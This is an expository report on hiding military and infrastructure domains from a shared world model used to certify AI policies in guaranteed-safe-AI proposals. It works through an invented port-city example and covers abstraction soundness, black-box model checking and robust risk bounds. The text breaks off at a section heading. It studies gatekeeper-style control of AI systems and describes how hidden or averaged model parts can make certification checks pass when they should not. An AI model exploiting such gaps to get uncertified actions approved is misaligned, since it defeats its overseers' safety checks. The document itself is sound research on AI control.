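# Leaving military and infrastructure domains out of a shared AI world model

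## The shared world model and three ways to hide part of it

A shared world model is a mathematical description of how the world responds to an AI system's actions. Several parties, possibly rivals, write it together. It is central to a family of proposals for making powerful AI safe without requiring anyone to trust the developer. The parties first agree on the model, then bargain over a specification, which is a formal statement of which outcomes are acceptable. They let an AI system act only if its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions from what it observes, has a certificate. A certificate is checkable evidence that the policy meets the specification within the world model.

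A model of everything that an advanced AI system might affect would include military forces and the power stations, pipelines and control networks whose weak points an enemy would most like to know. A government could therefore sincerely support the scheme and still withhold those parts. A hidden domain is any part of the world whose details are withheld from the shared model. Its owner is the state or operator that controls it and knows its details. Hidden domains raise the questions of whether a proof about the model still holds in the real world and how much useful AI becomes impossible to certify.

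### The Open Agency Architecture

In 2022 David Dalrymple, a software engineer known online as davidad, posted an early draft of the plan for a negotiated model in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. He went on to direct a British research programme along the same lines. In the draft, AI services write formal models from scientific data, and people review them roughly as programmers review code. A version-control system records who has approved each piece of the model, where one party defers to another, and where they agree to disagree. Other AI services help the stakeholders express what they want in the model's formal language. Training then produces candidate policies. A "bargaining solver" calculates how much each stakeholder values each policy and picks a Pareto-optimal one, meaning that no alternative would benefit one stakeholder without making another worse off.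 A collective review, perhaps by weighted majority vote, decides whether to deploy it.

The record of who defers to whom is the part of davidad's draft that comes closest to providing for hidden domains. Others might naturally defer to a navy's account of its own base, for example. But the draft covers only deferring to an expert about a text that everyone can read, which is a much smaller concession than deferring about a text that only its author has read.

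*Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, which Kolly and Segerie published in April 2023 with an annex largely written by Dalrymple, gives a plainer account. Stakeholders contribute differing world models as well as differing goals, and an international consortium builds the system. The latest credible date for the consortium to exist is 2029. Kolly and Segerie concede that nobody knows how much of human civilisation the model must contain, but they say the plan handles gaps in the model by being cautious. If an AI system's actions might interfere with experiments at CERN, the particle physics laboratory, the check should reject those actions even though the model contains no complete theory of physics.

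In the discussion under the essay, one reader asked whether the model would have to list every "zero-day", a software flaw that defenders do not yet know about. Another answered that it would not, because training would penalise any action unless the model could confidently rule out that it exploits such a flaw. The same reader acknowledged a drawback, since people also want an AI system to perform critical tasks, and if harmlessness were enough, "a sponge would do". A hidden domain poses a similar problem because the model lacks information about something that may be dangerous, and the safe response is to refuse. Unlike a zero-day, a hidden domain has an owner who could supply the missing information but has decided not to.

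One reply in the same discussion held that the formal models probably should not be public, because outsiders could steal them and use them to train their own systems. Keeping secrets between members of the consortium is harder than keeping them from outsiders, because the members have to accept the certificate.

### What the guarantee requires

The fullest statement of the idea comes from Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a position paper whose seventeen authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. An AI system is "guaranteed safe" in their sense if it comes with a quantitative safety guarantee that rests on a world model, a specification and a verifier, the last being the procedure that produces the certificate. Their definition sets three criteria:

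1. The specification encodes society's criteria for acceptable risk, which collective deliberation should ideally settle.
2. The verifier provides a quantitative guarantee, such as a proof or a bound on a probability, that the AI system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model.
3. The world model covers all potential future effects of the AI system and its environment that are relevant to the specification, and over-approximates them conservatively where that is feasible.

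An over-approximation is a model that allows everything the real system can do, and possibly more. If a bridge's load limit is between 40 and 50 tonnes and the model allows any limit from 30 to 60, a plan that works for every limit in the model also works on the real bridge.

The third criterion covers all relevant effects, but the word "relevant" still lets parties keep some details secret. They may leave out whatever makes no difference to the outcomes that the specification mentions, and they may describe the rest loosely as long as they err on the side of allowing too much. This is consistent with Dalrymple and colleagues' statement that the world model need not be "complete", and that the right level of detail depends on the specification and on where the AI system will operate. Neither the criterion nor this statement settles who judges relevance when only the owner can see what was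 left out. The phrase "if feasible" leaves a second gap, because it permits a model that does not over-approximate, and any errors in that model then carry over into the proof.

The paper's appendix makes the room for looseness precise. Let S be the set of world states, A the set of actions and O the set of observations. A world model is a function

m : S × A → P(Δ(O × S)).

Here Δ(O × S) stands for the probability distributions over the next observation and the next state, and P stands for sets of them. Given a state and an action, the model returns a set of these distributions, which can contain more than one. A specification assigns each pair of policy and world model a number between 0 and 1, which the verifier computes or estimates. The policy passes if the result falls within a range that the parties have agreed to permit.

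Sets are useful because they can represent what the modeller doesn't know. Dalrymple and colleagues introduce them for human behaviour, which they doubt anyone can model both legibly and accurately. They propose giving each person a set of possible behaviours and requiring the proof to hold for all of them. They extend this approach to other highly complex systems, and it also suits a hidden domain, where the set grows as the owner reveals less. A method is sound if its "safe" verdicts about the model also hold for the real system. Enlarging the set preserves soundness but makes the guarantee less useful. A large enough set yields a vacuous guarantee, a true bound too wide to inform a decision, such as "the risk is between 0 and 100%".

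### Omission, coarse-graining and black boxes

An invented example shows how the ways of hiding differ. A naval base shares a port city's power supply. The main substation can deliver 120 megawatts, and the city's demand peaks at 80 megawatts in the evening. The base draws between 2 and 30 megawatts, depending on which ships are in port and what they are doing. The navy keeps this pattern secret because a rival could use it to infer when ships leave. An AI system decides when to charge the city's electric buses and storage batteries, which can draw up to 30 megawatts. Under the specification, the load must never exceed the substation's capacity, because an overload would black out the hospital.

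**Omission** leaves the hidden domain out, as if it had no effect on the rest. The model shows 40 megawatts to spare at the evening peak, so a policy that charges at the full 30 passes the check comfortably. On a night when the fleet is in port, the true load reaches 140 megawatts and the substation trips. The proof contains no errors, but it doesn't apply to the real city because the model omitted the naval base.

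Omitting a domain does no harm when it is irrelevant to the specification. If the base ran on its own generators, with no cable to the city, the model could omit it without affecting this specification. A weaker defence is that the missing part rarely matters, and Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for that case. If a model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that is provably safe in the model stays safe over n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance each hour that the base makes the model wrong, the guaranteed probability of safety over a 720-hour month is only about 49%. Outsiders have no basis for estimating ε, and the navy, which does, has a motive to understate it.

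**Coarse-graining** keeps the hidden domain but merges many of its detailed states into a few. The navy might agree to share two states, "quiet" for every load up to 10 megawatts and "busy" for every load up to 30, while keeping the names and movements of its ships secret. If the AI system can read the current state and cut charging as fast as the base can change, a certified policy may charge at 30 megawatts when the base is quiet and at 10 when it is busy, and the substation never exceeds 120.

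Whether the check is safe depends on how the owner merges the states. If "busy" stood for an average load of 20 megawatts, the check would approve 20 megawatts of charging, and the real total could reach 130. Most people would use averages to blur data, but averages are unsound here. A rival who sees the signal switch between "quiet" and "busy" also learns something about the fleet. The navy could avoid this by merging the two states into one, "up to 30", but the city would then have to limit its evening charging to 10 megawatts every night.

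States have accepted deliberate blurring before. The Open Skies Treaty let countries fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory, but only with certified sensors whose resolution was fixed in advance.

A **black box** is a component with known connections to the rest of the model and unknown contents. Here the connection is a cable that can carry 50 megawatts. The parties know only this limit, so they must allow for any draw up to 50, which together with the city's 80 would overload the substation even with no buses charging. The method is sound, but it doesn't help the city, because no charging policy can be certified for the evening peak even though the true load without charging never exceeds 110. The navy can add a declared interface, in which it states limits on what the black box will do at its connections and under what conditions. If it promises never to draw more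 than 30 megawatts, 10 become available for charging again, provided that the other parties have grounds to believe the promise.

Dalrymple and colleagues set out a scale of world models. At its most demanding level there is no world model, and the specification must hold in every possible world. A bare black box comes close to this level. They allow a single system to mix levels, with rigorous models of its own engineering and weaker ones of society, so the framework doesn't rule out a black box inside an otherwise detailed model. But a military base differs from most things that modellers treat as unknown, because somebody knows exactly what it will do and has a stake in it. That is a reason to require a proof that covers every allowed behaviour rather than assign probabilities, which an owner could quietly falsify.

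This example is easier than it could be because the specification concerns only the city's side of the cable. Suppose it also forbade the AI system to disable the base's air-defence radar. Dalrymple and colleagues require a world model to describe states in enough detail to express the specification, and a model that omits the radar cannot express that rule. Over-approximating the load would not help. The parties would need a visible proxy for the harm, such as a minimum voltage at the cable, and would have to trust the navy's assurance that the proxy is good enough.

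### Why owners hide, and why infrastructure is the awkward case

Military owners have obvious reasons to withhold information about their systems, and the same reasons apply to civilian systems. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, consider a joint project, much like a shared world model, to estimate the danger that AI-driven cyberattacks pose to domestic digital infrastructure. Doing it properly may require in-depth knowledge of that infrastructure, and so may mean giving that knowledge to a rival, which they expect many governments to refuse. They also warn that inspectors who visit a data centre to confirm one claim about its hardware could learn details of its vulnerabilities. Rivals do sometimes share sensitive safety technology. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs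 for permissive action links, the devices that block unauthorised nuclear detonation. Bucknall and colleagues attribute this partly to the simplicity of the early devices, which American officials could explain without revealing weapons secrets. A working model of a national grid is far more complex than those devices.

Infrastructure is also where the proponents most want to use certified AI. Dalrymple and colleagues describe securing water supplies, power grids, nuclear plants, dams and communications as a particularly significant application. A proof that an AI controller avoids blackouts has to consider which lines and transformers bring down the rest of the grid when they fail, and an attacker wants that same list. The grid's details therefore can't be left out of the model, whereas a naval base's can be when the AI system only charges buses. The grid's owner could build the full model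 privately and satisfy itself that the controller is safe, but its neighbours and rivals could not check the certificate. Dalrymple and colleagues count checking with minimal trust among the main attractions of the approach. They also praise it for letting outsiders challenge the assumptions behind a safety claim, which is hard to do when those assumptions are secret.

### Where the proposal stands

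The main attempt to build any of this is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's founding thesis, proposed a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI system act only with a certificate, based on models covering all the causal pathways by which it might do harm. Groups of stakeholders would deliberate over acceptable risks with the help of formal bargaining methods. He hoped that a successful demonstration would change the strategic situation between AI powers. He thought cooperation could become a rational choice for all of them if the safe route took less than 15 years and delivered more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI along the way. His first example of an early use was balancing electricity grids, and ARIA (2024) described better performance of critical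 infrastructure as the mark of success. By April 2025, nine British teams were working on quantitative guarantees for safety-critical uses, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

The programme changed course that November. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general-purpose AI had improved faster than he had planned for, so a dedicated effort to train specialised models was no longer worthwhile. The programme shifted its money and attention to a broader toolkit for mathematical proof. His leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections on which power grids, water systems and air traffic control now depend. ARIA later cancelled a planned funding round for AI systems that control physical plant. The original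 plan had allowed for the possibility that high-risk AI would not become openly available, but according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page, events have ruled this out. The latest round of applied work consists of eight cybersecurity projects worth £22 million. The earlier projects on physical systems ran to their scheduled ends, but the programme will produce less direct evidence about certified control of infrastructure than it promised in 2024.

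In May 2026 Nora Ammann, who had succeeded Dalrymple as director, wrote in *Safeguarded AI*, a second version of the thesis, that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow had become "less likely", and she turned the programme towards making society more resilient. Her judgement weakens the case for expecting rival states to negotiate a common model soon. Secrecy is still a problem on a smaller scale, whenever a regulator has to accept a safety case from a company that wants to protect its designs. Ammann's thesis lists energy dispatch, airspace management and water operations among possible later applications, and all of them have owners with information to protect.

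She also comes closer to the subject than anyone else in this line of work. In some contexts, she writes, people will need certificates that others can check independently without seeing the sensitive information behind them. She suggests starting from cryptographic proofs and secure hardware, which still need adapting. This approach would protect an owner's details while someone checks a finished proof, but it leaves open what the parties should write into a shared model when one of them will not describe its own part. Searches of preprints and the wider web found no work that directly addresses that question, so an answer has to come from neighbouring fields, beginning with what logicians and computer scientists have proved about systems with an unknown component.

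## What logic guarantees when a component is unknown

Logicians and chip designers have dealt with unknown components for decades, usually because a system was too large to check all at once or because nobody had yet designed one of its parts. Their basic results concern only what can and cannot happen, not how likely it is.

### Merging states

The simplest world model of this kind is a transition system. It has a set of states, the possible steps between them, one or more initial states, and labels that record which facts hold in each state. A run is a sequence of steps from an initial state. An AI system's policy and its surroundings together form one transition system.

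Coarse-graining turns a transition system into a smaller one, called an abstraction. Piribauer and Zschuppe (2026), in *The Modal Logic of Abstraction Refinement*, define an abstraction by three conditions. States may merge only if they carry the same labels. One merged state has a step to another exactly when some real state in the first has a step to some real state in the second. A merged state is initial when it contains a real initial state. The abstraction keeps every real run, so it is an over-approximation.

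Dalrymple and colleagues use a similar idea at the second most demanding level of their scale of world models, where the model has to be a "sound abstraction" of the laws of physics. Let X be the real states, with dynamics f : X → Δ(X), and let A be the abstract states, with dynamics g : A → Δ(A). A relation a : X → P(A) links each real state to the abstract states that stand for it. The abstraction is sound if

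f ∘ a ⪯ a ∘ g,

which one reads from left to right. Taking a real step and then blurring the result must never lead outside what the model allows when one blurs first and then takes an abstract step. Without probabilities, the condition is that if the real system can go from x to x′, every abstract state that stands for x has a step to some abstract state that stands for x′.

*S³* (2026), a paper on simplifying models of physical systems, defines an abstract model as sound only if it contains all the real states, initial states and one-step transitions. If a navy forgets to include one unusual way of switching on its equipment, its model is unsound, even if it described everything else honestly.

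### Why "never" carries over and "can" does not

Suppose that the specification forbids any state with the label "hospital dark", and that the abstract model has no run to such a state. The real system then has no such run either:

1. Assume the opposite, that a real run x₀ → x₁ → … → xₙ ends with the hospital dark.
2. The abstract model has an initial state that stands for x₀.
3. By the soundness condition, that state has a step to one that stands for x₁, which has a step to one that stands for x₂, and so on up to xₙ.
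4. Merged states carry the same labels as the real states inside them, so the last abstract state also has the label "hospital dark".
5. The abstract model therefore has a run to a dark hospital, which contradicts the check.

The same argument applies to every claim about all runs, such as "each overload alarm eventually clears". An owner can remove as much detail from its domain's model as it likes, and a "safe" verdict on such a claim will still be correct as long as the simplified model still allows every step the real system can take.

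A claim that something *can* happen, however, may be true in a simplified model and false in the real system. Piribauer and Zschuppe illustrate this with a number x that goes up or down by 1 at every step. If x starts at 0, it is odd after three steps and so cannot be 0. But a model that merges all the positive numbers into one state and all the negative numbers into another has a run from zero to positive, to positive again and back to zero, so in the model x can be 0 after three steps. In the real system, this run would need a step from 1 to 2 followed immediately by a step from 1 to 0, which is impossible. Splitting "positive" into "exactly 1" and "2 or more", and the negative numbers in the same way, removes the false run.

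The naval base in the port city can cause the same error. Suppose the shared model allows the base to go from "busy" to "quiet" within an hour, because on some nights it does. When the whole fleet is in port, the base stays busy until morning. The city can't return to full-rate charging within an hour on those nights, although in the model it always can.

Specifications for AI systems will probably include claims of this type, such as that operators can always switch off a controller or restore supply after a fault. In formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves things about systems, a "safety" property means roughly that nothing bad ever happens. Dalrymple and colleagues use the word more broadly, for the most important specifications of correct behaviour, so over-approximation may not protect some of their specifications.

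The word "sound" can also mislead here. In automated planning, *Using Large Language Models for Abstraction of Planning Domains* (2025) defines a "sound abstraction" by a stronger, two-way match between the abstract and detailed models. Under that definition, if the abstract theory implies that a series of actions achieves a goal, the detailed system has some way of carrying it out. Two governments could both ask for a sound model and mean different things, and only the planning definition would preserve the claim that operators can reach the off switch.

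### What a failed check means

When a "never" claim fails in an abstract model, the checker can usually produce a run that ends in harm, but that run may not be possible in the real system. *Model Checking as Program Verification by Abstract Interpretation (Extended Version)* (2025) uses the example of a traffic light and the claim that no car ever drives on red. If an abstract check confirms the claim, the claim also holds for the real system, but a failed check may be a false alarm. A failed check shows only that the disclosed information is insufficient for a proof.

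Engineers normally replay the suspicious run on the full system. If the run is spurious, they split the merged states that produced it and check again. If the domain is hidden, only its owner can replay the run, and every split reveals more of what the owner wanted to hide. More detail also doesn't always help settle a "can" claim. Piribauer and Zschuppe prove that some systems have properties that further refinement can always make true and can always make false again. A government that discloses its domain in stages could see the apparent answer change each time.

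### Answers of true, false and unknown

A model with two kinds of step avoids false "can" verdicts. Chatzieleftheriou, Bonakdarpour and colleagues (2015), in *Abstract Model Repair*, use such models to find and correct design errors. A "may" step leads from one merged state to another if *some* real state in the first has a step into the second. A "must" step exists only if *every* real state in the first has one. A label can be true, false or unknown, and it is unknown when the merged states disagree about it. The checker then uses whichever kind of step is the cautious choice for the claim:

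| Claim | True if | False if |
|---|---|---|
| Harm never occurs | every state on every may-path is definitely harmless | some must-path reaches definite harm |
| A good outcome can occur | some must-path definitely reaches it | no may-path could reach it |

In all other cases the answer is "unknown". Chatzieleftheriou and colleagues restate a theorem that any definite answer, true or false, also holds in the real system. An "unknown" answer leaves both possibilities open. Their running example is a door that opens after a three-digit code. If one merges all the closed-door states, the next digit opens the door from some of them but not from others. The step from closed to open is then a may step but not a must step, so whether the door can open at the next digit is unknown.

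To supply may steps for a hidden domain, the navy states the outer limits of what its base might do. To supply must steps, it states something the base can do from every hidden state, such as dropping to 10 megawatts within an hour whatever ships are in port. A rival learns more about readiness from the second statement. That statement is also less useful to the city than it might appear, because a must-path shows that an outcome is possible, but not that the city can bring it about when the navy is unwilling.

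### When leaving a domain out is exact

Omission deletes steps as well as states, so the proof for "never" claims doesn't apply to it. Omission can produce a false "safe" verdict even in a system with four states. In one such system, the hospital is lit or dark, the fleet is away or in port, and the policy always charges the city's buses at the full 30 megawatts.

| Real state | Possible next states |
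|---|---|
| Fleet away, hospital lit (initial) | fleet away, lit; fleet in port, lit |
| Fleet in port, hospital lit | fleet in port, dark |
| Fleet in port, hospital dark | fleet in port, dark; fleet away, dark |
| Fleet away, hospital dark | fleet away, dark; fleet in port, dark |

The hospital loses power in two steps, when the fleet arrives and then the substation trips. If the model leaves out the fleet, "lit" can lead only back to itself, so the policy passes. If the model instead merges the two lit states, before and after the fleet arrives, "lit" can lead to itself or to "dark", so the policy fails, as it should. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a world model predicts that a route is safe because it has no data on the forklifts that use the route. As a remedy, the paper proposes that the verifier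 mark the route as uncertified.

Omission is exact when nothing in the hidden domain influences, directly or indirectly, anything that the specification mentions. Verifiers test this with a procedure called cone-of-influence reduction. They start with the variables in the specification and add every variable that helps determine the next value of one already on the list. They repeat this until the list, called the cone of influence, stops growing. They can then delete all other variables without changing the truth of any "never" or "can" claim about the variables that remain.

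The AI system may affect the naval base to any extent, provided that no effect comes back to the substation, the hospital or the policy. The policy has to be part of the calculation. If the AI system sets its charging rate by the market price of electricity, everything that moves the price enters the cone, including a base that has no cable to the city but buys its power in the same market.

How much a modeller can drop also depends on the type of claim. *Static Analysis using Parameterised Boolean Equation Systems* describes four versions of a similar analysis for computer programs. The version that preserves only which code a program can reach keeps the fewest variables. Preserving safety properties requires keeping more, and the version that also preserves claims that something eventually happens keeps the most.

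To compute the cone, the parties need to know what feeds into what, but not how the hidden parts work. This makes the test attractive to owners, though a list of dependencies can be sensitive because it might show which civilian power line or telephone exchange a base relies on. A domain as large as a country's armed forces is unlikely to fall entirely outside the cone of a specification about public safety.

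### Checking around a black box

A hidden domain inside the cone has to stay in the model as a black box. *Symbolic Model Checking for Incomplete Designs With Flexible Modeling of Unknowns* (Nopper and Scholl, 2013) presents a method for checking digital circuits that contain such boxes. The contents can be any circuit with the right inputs and outputs and any amount of memory. A claim is *valid* if it holds for every possible choice of contents, and *realizable* if it holds for at least one.

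Certifying a policy as safe when one component is a black box requires validity, meaning that the policy is safe whatever the component contains. Realizability, meaning that the policy is safe for at least one possible version of the component, is useful for rejecting policies. If a policy would be unsafe whatever the naval base contained, the other parties can reject it without asking the navy anything.

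Nopper and Scholl's program computes one set of states that definitely satisfy the claim and another set that possibly satisfy it. Both sets are approximate, so the first may be too small and the second too large. If all the initial states are in the "definite" set, the claim is valid. If any initial state is missing from the "possible" set, the claim isn't realizable. Otherwise the program returns "unknown". Negation swaps the roles of the two sets, since a state definitely satisfies "not P" when it is outside the "possible" set for P. This method is close to three-valued checking, but it removes a component, whereas three-valued checking merges states.

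The result depends on how the program represents the unknown component's outputs. The method that needs the least computation uses the same "unknown" symbol for every output. This doesn't distinguish one unknown from another, so it can't be used to show that an unknown signal equals itself. A method that needs more computation gives each output its own variable. The most accurate method also fixes that variable's value within each state, which rules out impossible cases where an output is 0 in one part of the argument and 1 in another.

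One way to check a system with an unknown box is to replace each of the box's outputs with a free signal, which the checker may set to anything at any step, and then run an ordinary check. If a claim about all runs passes, the result can be trusted because the free signal covers everything the box could do. For other claims, Nopper and Scholl show that this method can both pass false claims and reject true ones. For example, the claim that an output can become 0 passes with a free signal but is false if the box always outputs 1. In another of their circuits, the box does not receive the latest input, so its next output cannot depend on that input, whatever the box contains. The check rejects this true claim because a free signal can vary with inputs the box does not receive.

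If the box could contain anything, treating its outputs as free signals loses no precision when checking a plain claim that harm never occurs. Any run that ends in harm uses a finite sequence of outputs from the box, and the box could contain a circuit that counts the steps and plays exactly that sequence. So if the free-signal check fails, some possible box would cause the harm, and a better prover could not produce a valid certificate. In the port city, a policy that fails this check will keep failing until the navy discloses something about the box or the city changes the policy or the equipment around the box.

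### Proofs with most of the system hidden

Nopper and Scholl tested their method on an arithmetic unit, the part of a processor that adds, multiplies and combines bits. They checked whether an instruction to combine two registers (small memories that each hold one number) by "exclusive or" always puts the correct result in a third register on schedule. They tested a correct version and one with a deliberate fault, each with 16 registers, and stopped any run that reached 12,000 seconds.

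| Parts hidden from the checker | Time to refute the faulty 8-bit unit | Time to prove the correct 64-bit unit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,781 seconds | no result; time ran out even at 8 bits |
| Adder and multiplier | 13.9 seconds | 2,284 seconds |
| Adder, multiplier and 12 registers | 1.9 seconds | 288 seconds |

In a larger version, they hid the adder, the multiplier and 252 of 256 registers, and still proved the claim for 64-bit numbers in 141 seconds. They had to choose the right precision for each hidden part. When they modelled every hidden part as accurately as possible, the program could not get beyond 4-bit numbers in a day, and the proof failed with a coarser model of the adder and multiplier.

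All of these hidden parts lay inside the cone of influence, so cone-of-influence reduction could not have removed them. The proof works because the visible control logic does not use the adder or multiplier when the instruction is "exclusive or". A similar arrangement could help the port city: if a visible circuit breaker cut the base's supply at 30 megawatts, the other parties could rely on that limit without knowing anything about the base. The navy might not accept such a device, however.

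The second test, which is closer to real infrastructure, models six trains on 66 track segments of Germany's high-speed network, with a controller that grants or refuses access to each segment. The full model has 1,096 bits of memory. To prove that two trains never occupy the same segment, Nopper and Scholl hid every segment that was not on both trains' schedules. This left between 18% and 52% of the memory visible, and they proved the claim for all 12 pairs of trains whose routes overlapped. Two other tools worked from the full model, with a limit of one day and 4 gigabytes of memory for each pair. One tool could not prove the claim for any pair, and the other proved it for only one, in 54 minutes. Nopper and Scholl's method took 53 seconds for that pair.

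They also checked a "can" claim, that whenever a train requests a segment, it gets that segment in at least one possible future. For this claim, they hid the segments that the train never uses. They proved five of six cases, and the slowest proof took more than ten hours. An ordinary over-approximation could not have certified any of them.

These experiments show that a claim can be proved with most of a system hidden, but the conditions were favourable. Nopper and Scholl had the whole design and hid parts they expected to be irrelevant, to save computing time. A government would hide the sensitive parts, and the claim may depend on them. The method can also return "unknown" when nothing is wrong. When Nopper and Scholl hid the entire calculating part of the arithmetic unit, the program proved within 18 seconds that the current state determines the registers' contents two cycles ahead, but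 it reached no verdict for three cycles.

### Several owners with secrets

A shared world model would have several black boxes, belonging to owners who hide information from one another. Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner proved in 1990 that if the boxes may have unlimited memory, no algorithm can decide in all such cases whether boxes that satisfy a given specification exist (realizability). *Parameterized Synthesis* (2014) sets out the standard argument, which turns any computer program into a specification for two boxes that cannot observe each other. On a signal, each box has to print the successive stages of the program's run, and the specification compares the two printouts. Because neither box can detect when the other received its signal, both must print the program's real run to satisfy the specification. Suitable boxes exist exactly when the program eventually stops, and no algorithm can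 decide for every program whether it stops.

Bernd Finkbeiner and Sven Schewe later found that the problem is undecidable exactly when two components each receive information hidden from the other, as *Distributed Synthesis for Parameterized Temporal Logics* (2017) explains. According to *Symmetric Synthesis* (2017), it stays decidable if the components can be ranked by how much they know. Two rival navies can't be ranked this way, because each knows things the other doesn't. Communication can help, and *Distributed LTL Synthesis under Arbitrary Message Adversaries* (2026) works out how reliable it has to be between two components. Even in the decidable cases, the worst-case computing time grows at least doubly exponentially with the size of the problem.

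Boxes with no memory are simpler but still hard to analyze. *Clausal Abstraction for DQBF (full version)* (2018) considers whether such boxes can be filled in so that a circuit matches a reference design. *Dependency Stochastic Boolean Satisfiability* (2019) reports that this problem is NEXPTIME-complete, which implies exponential computing time in the worst cases.

If the owners declare a maximum amount of memory, an exact answer is possible in principle, because the number of possible contents is finite. Nopper and Scholl tried this on an arbiter, a circuit that gives several clients access to a shared resource one at a time. For three clients, their program took 0.39 seconds to show that one bit of memory is too little, but nearly seven hours to show that two bits are enough. The method is far too slow for hidden domains of any realistic size.

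These limits matter more for negotiation than for certificates. To certify that harm never occurs, the claim only needs to be valid, which the free-signal check can decide for any number of boxes. The undecidable problem arises earlier, when the parties want to know whether some combination of acceptable behaviour by all the owners would make a proposed policy safe. No general procedure can determine whether such an agreement is possible.

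Outsiders could expose a false declaration by the navy by testing a black box through its connections, but such testing could not replace the declaration. *Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Checking for Fast Bug Detection* (2025) treats it as a fast way to find faults, but warns that nobody can be sure of a model learned this way without strong and usually unrealistic assumptions, such as a limit on the number of internal states.

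## How wide the risk bounds become, and how declared limits narrow them

The proofs so far show only whether harm can happen. Operators of hospitals and power grids have to accept some risk, so a realistic specification limits the probability of harm. If part of the model is hidden, a sound upper bound on that probability has to cover everything the hidden part might do, and the bound can become so high that no useful policy meets the specification.

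### Known odds and unknown odds

A Markov decision process is the standard model for decisions with known odds. For every state s and action a, it gives the probability P(s, a, s′) of each possible next state s′. Once a policy fixes the actions, the risk of harm is a single number that anyone with the model can calculate.

An interval Markov decision process gives a lower and an upper limit for each probability instead of an exact value. A robust Markov decision process is more general and allows any set of probability distributions for each state and action. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) surveys the methods for both and describes the calculation as a game in which the AI system chooses an action, then an imaginary opponent called "nature" chooses the most harmful distribution in the set.

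Let rₙ(s) be the highest risk of harm within n steps from state s under a given policy. Harmful states always have risk 1, and every other state has risk 0 when no steps remain. The worst case follows by working backwards:

rₙ₊₁(s) = max over P in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ P(s′) · rₙ(s′).

Here a is the action that the policy takes in state s, 𝒫(s, a) is the set of allowed distributions, and the sum runs over all next states. Replacing "max" with "min" gives the best case. Finding the safest policy, rather than checking a given one, also requires choosing the least risky action at every step.

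The worst distribution is easy to find when each probability is given as an interval. Suppose that an hour can end in normal supply (probability 0.7 to 0.95), a voltage dip (0.04 to 0.2) or a blackout (0.001 to 0.2). The lower limits add up to 0.741, which leaves 0.259 to assign, starting with the worst outcome. Raising the blackout probability to its upper limit of 0.2 uses 0.199. The remaining 0.06 raises the dip to 0.1, and normal supply stays at 0.7.

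### Ten hours in the port city

The following probabilities for the port city and its naval base are invented. An AI system schedules the city's power for ten hours. In a normal hour, the hospital has a 0.001 chance of losing power. In an hour when the base surges, meaning it suddenly draws far more power than usual, the chance is 0.2. The parties have agreed that the risk over the ten hours must not exceed 2%.

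If the model omits the base, every hour in it is normal. The hospital keeps its power throughout with probability 0.999¹⁰, so the calculated risk is 1.0%. The policy passes, but it shouldn't, because nothing in the real city prevents a surge.

If the base is an unrestricted black box, the hourly risk can be anything from 0.001 to 0.2. In the worst case it is 0.2 every hour, so the risk over ten hours is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. The best case is still 1.0%, as before. A guarantee that the risk lies between 1% and 89% is true but useless for checking whether it stays within a 2% limit.

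Assuming even odds of a surge would be a mistake, because nobody has measured the odds. If the base surged in each hour with probability one half, the hourly risk would average 0.1005 and the ten-hour risk would be 65%. That figure looks more informative than a range from 1% to 89%, but the true risk could be much higher or lower. Dalrymple and colleagues want world models to handle both Bayesian uncertainty, where the modeller can put odds on the possibilities, and Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, where the modeller can't.

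The three answers of the logical methods (true, false and unknown) also apply to claims about probabilities. Arora and Rao (2017), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Incomplete Models*, study systems with known probabilities in which some facts about the states are unknown. They run an ordinary checker twice, first counting every unknown fact against the claim and then counting every one in its favour. The claim is true if it passes the first run, false if it fails the second, and unknown otherwise. By the same reasoning, the answer for the port city is unknown, because the policy fails the 2% limit if the base always surges and passes if it never does.

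### Merging states, and the trouble with averages

The navy might prefer to blur its part of the model by merging states. This loses nothing if the process is "lumpable", meaning that all the detailed states in a merged group have the same probability of moving to any given group. When an AI system is acting, this has to hold for each of its actions. Suppose the navy's model has thousands of states that record which ships are at which berth. If the hospital's risk is 0.001 in every state without a surge, and all those states have the same chance of leading to a surge, the navy can merge them into one "normal" state and every risk calculated from the blurred model will be exact.

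If the odds differ within a group, the merged model has to average them, weighting each detailed state by its probability given that the system is somewhere in the group. Michel and Siegle (2024) explain in *Formal Error Bounds for the State Space Reduction of Markov Chains* that the merged model goes wrong by treating these weights as fixed, when in general they change over time.

Suppose the fleet is in port one night in 250, and on that night the base surges in all ten hours. The hospital's average hourly risk is then 0.996 × 0.001 + 0.004 × 0.2, or about 0.0018. A model with that hourly risk gives 1.8% for any ten-hour night, so the policy passes the 2% limit. The true risk is 1.0% on 249 of the nights and 89% on the night the fleet is in port, so passing the limit does not guarantee a risk below 2% on each night.

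Michel and Siegle's bound shows where the error comes from. Let P be the table of real transition probabilities, Π the table for the merged model, and A the weights that spread each merged state back over its detailed states. After k steps, the total error in the probabilities of all the detailed states is at most

(error at the start) + k × ‖ΠA − AP‖.

ΠA means taking a step in the merged model and then spreading the result, while AP means spreading first and then taking a real step. If the two agree, merging adds no error. In the port city they differ by about 0.0016 an hour. The probability of any one event can shift by at most half the total error, so over ten hours the merged model's risk is within 0.8 percentage points of the average over many nights. That average is 1.3%, so the model's 1.8% is a fair estimate of it. But on a fleet night, the error at the start is 1.992 out of a possible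 2, so the bound barely limits the risk.

An average can therefore be acceptable if the specification limits the long-run rate of harm and the future resembles the past. A crisis that kept the fleet in port for a month would break the second condition. Outsiders wouldn't know that the weights had changed, since the navy is hiding the fleet's position.

### Declaring a limit on surges

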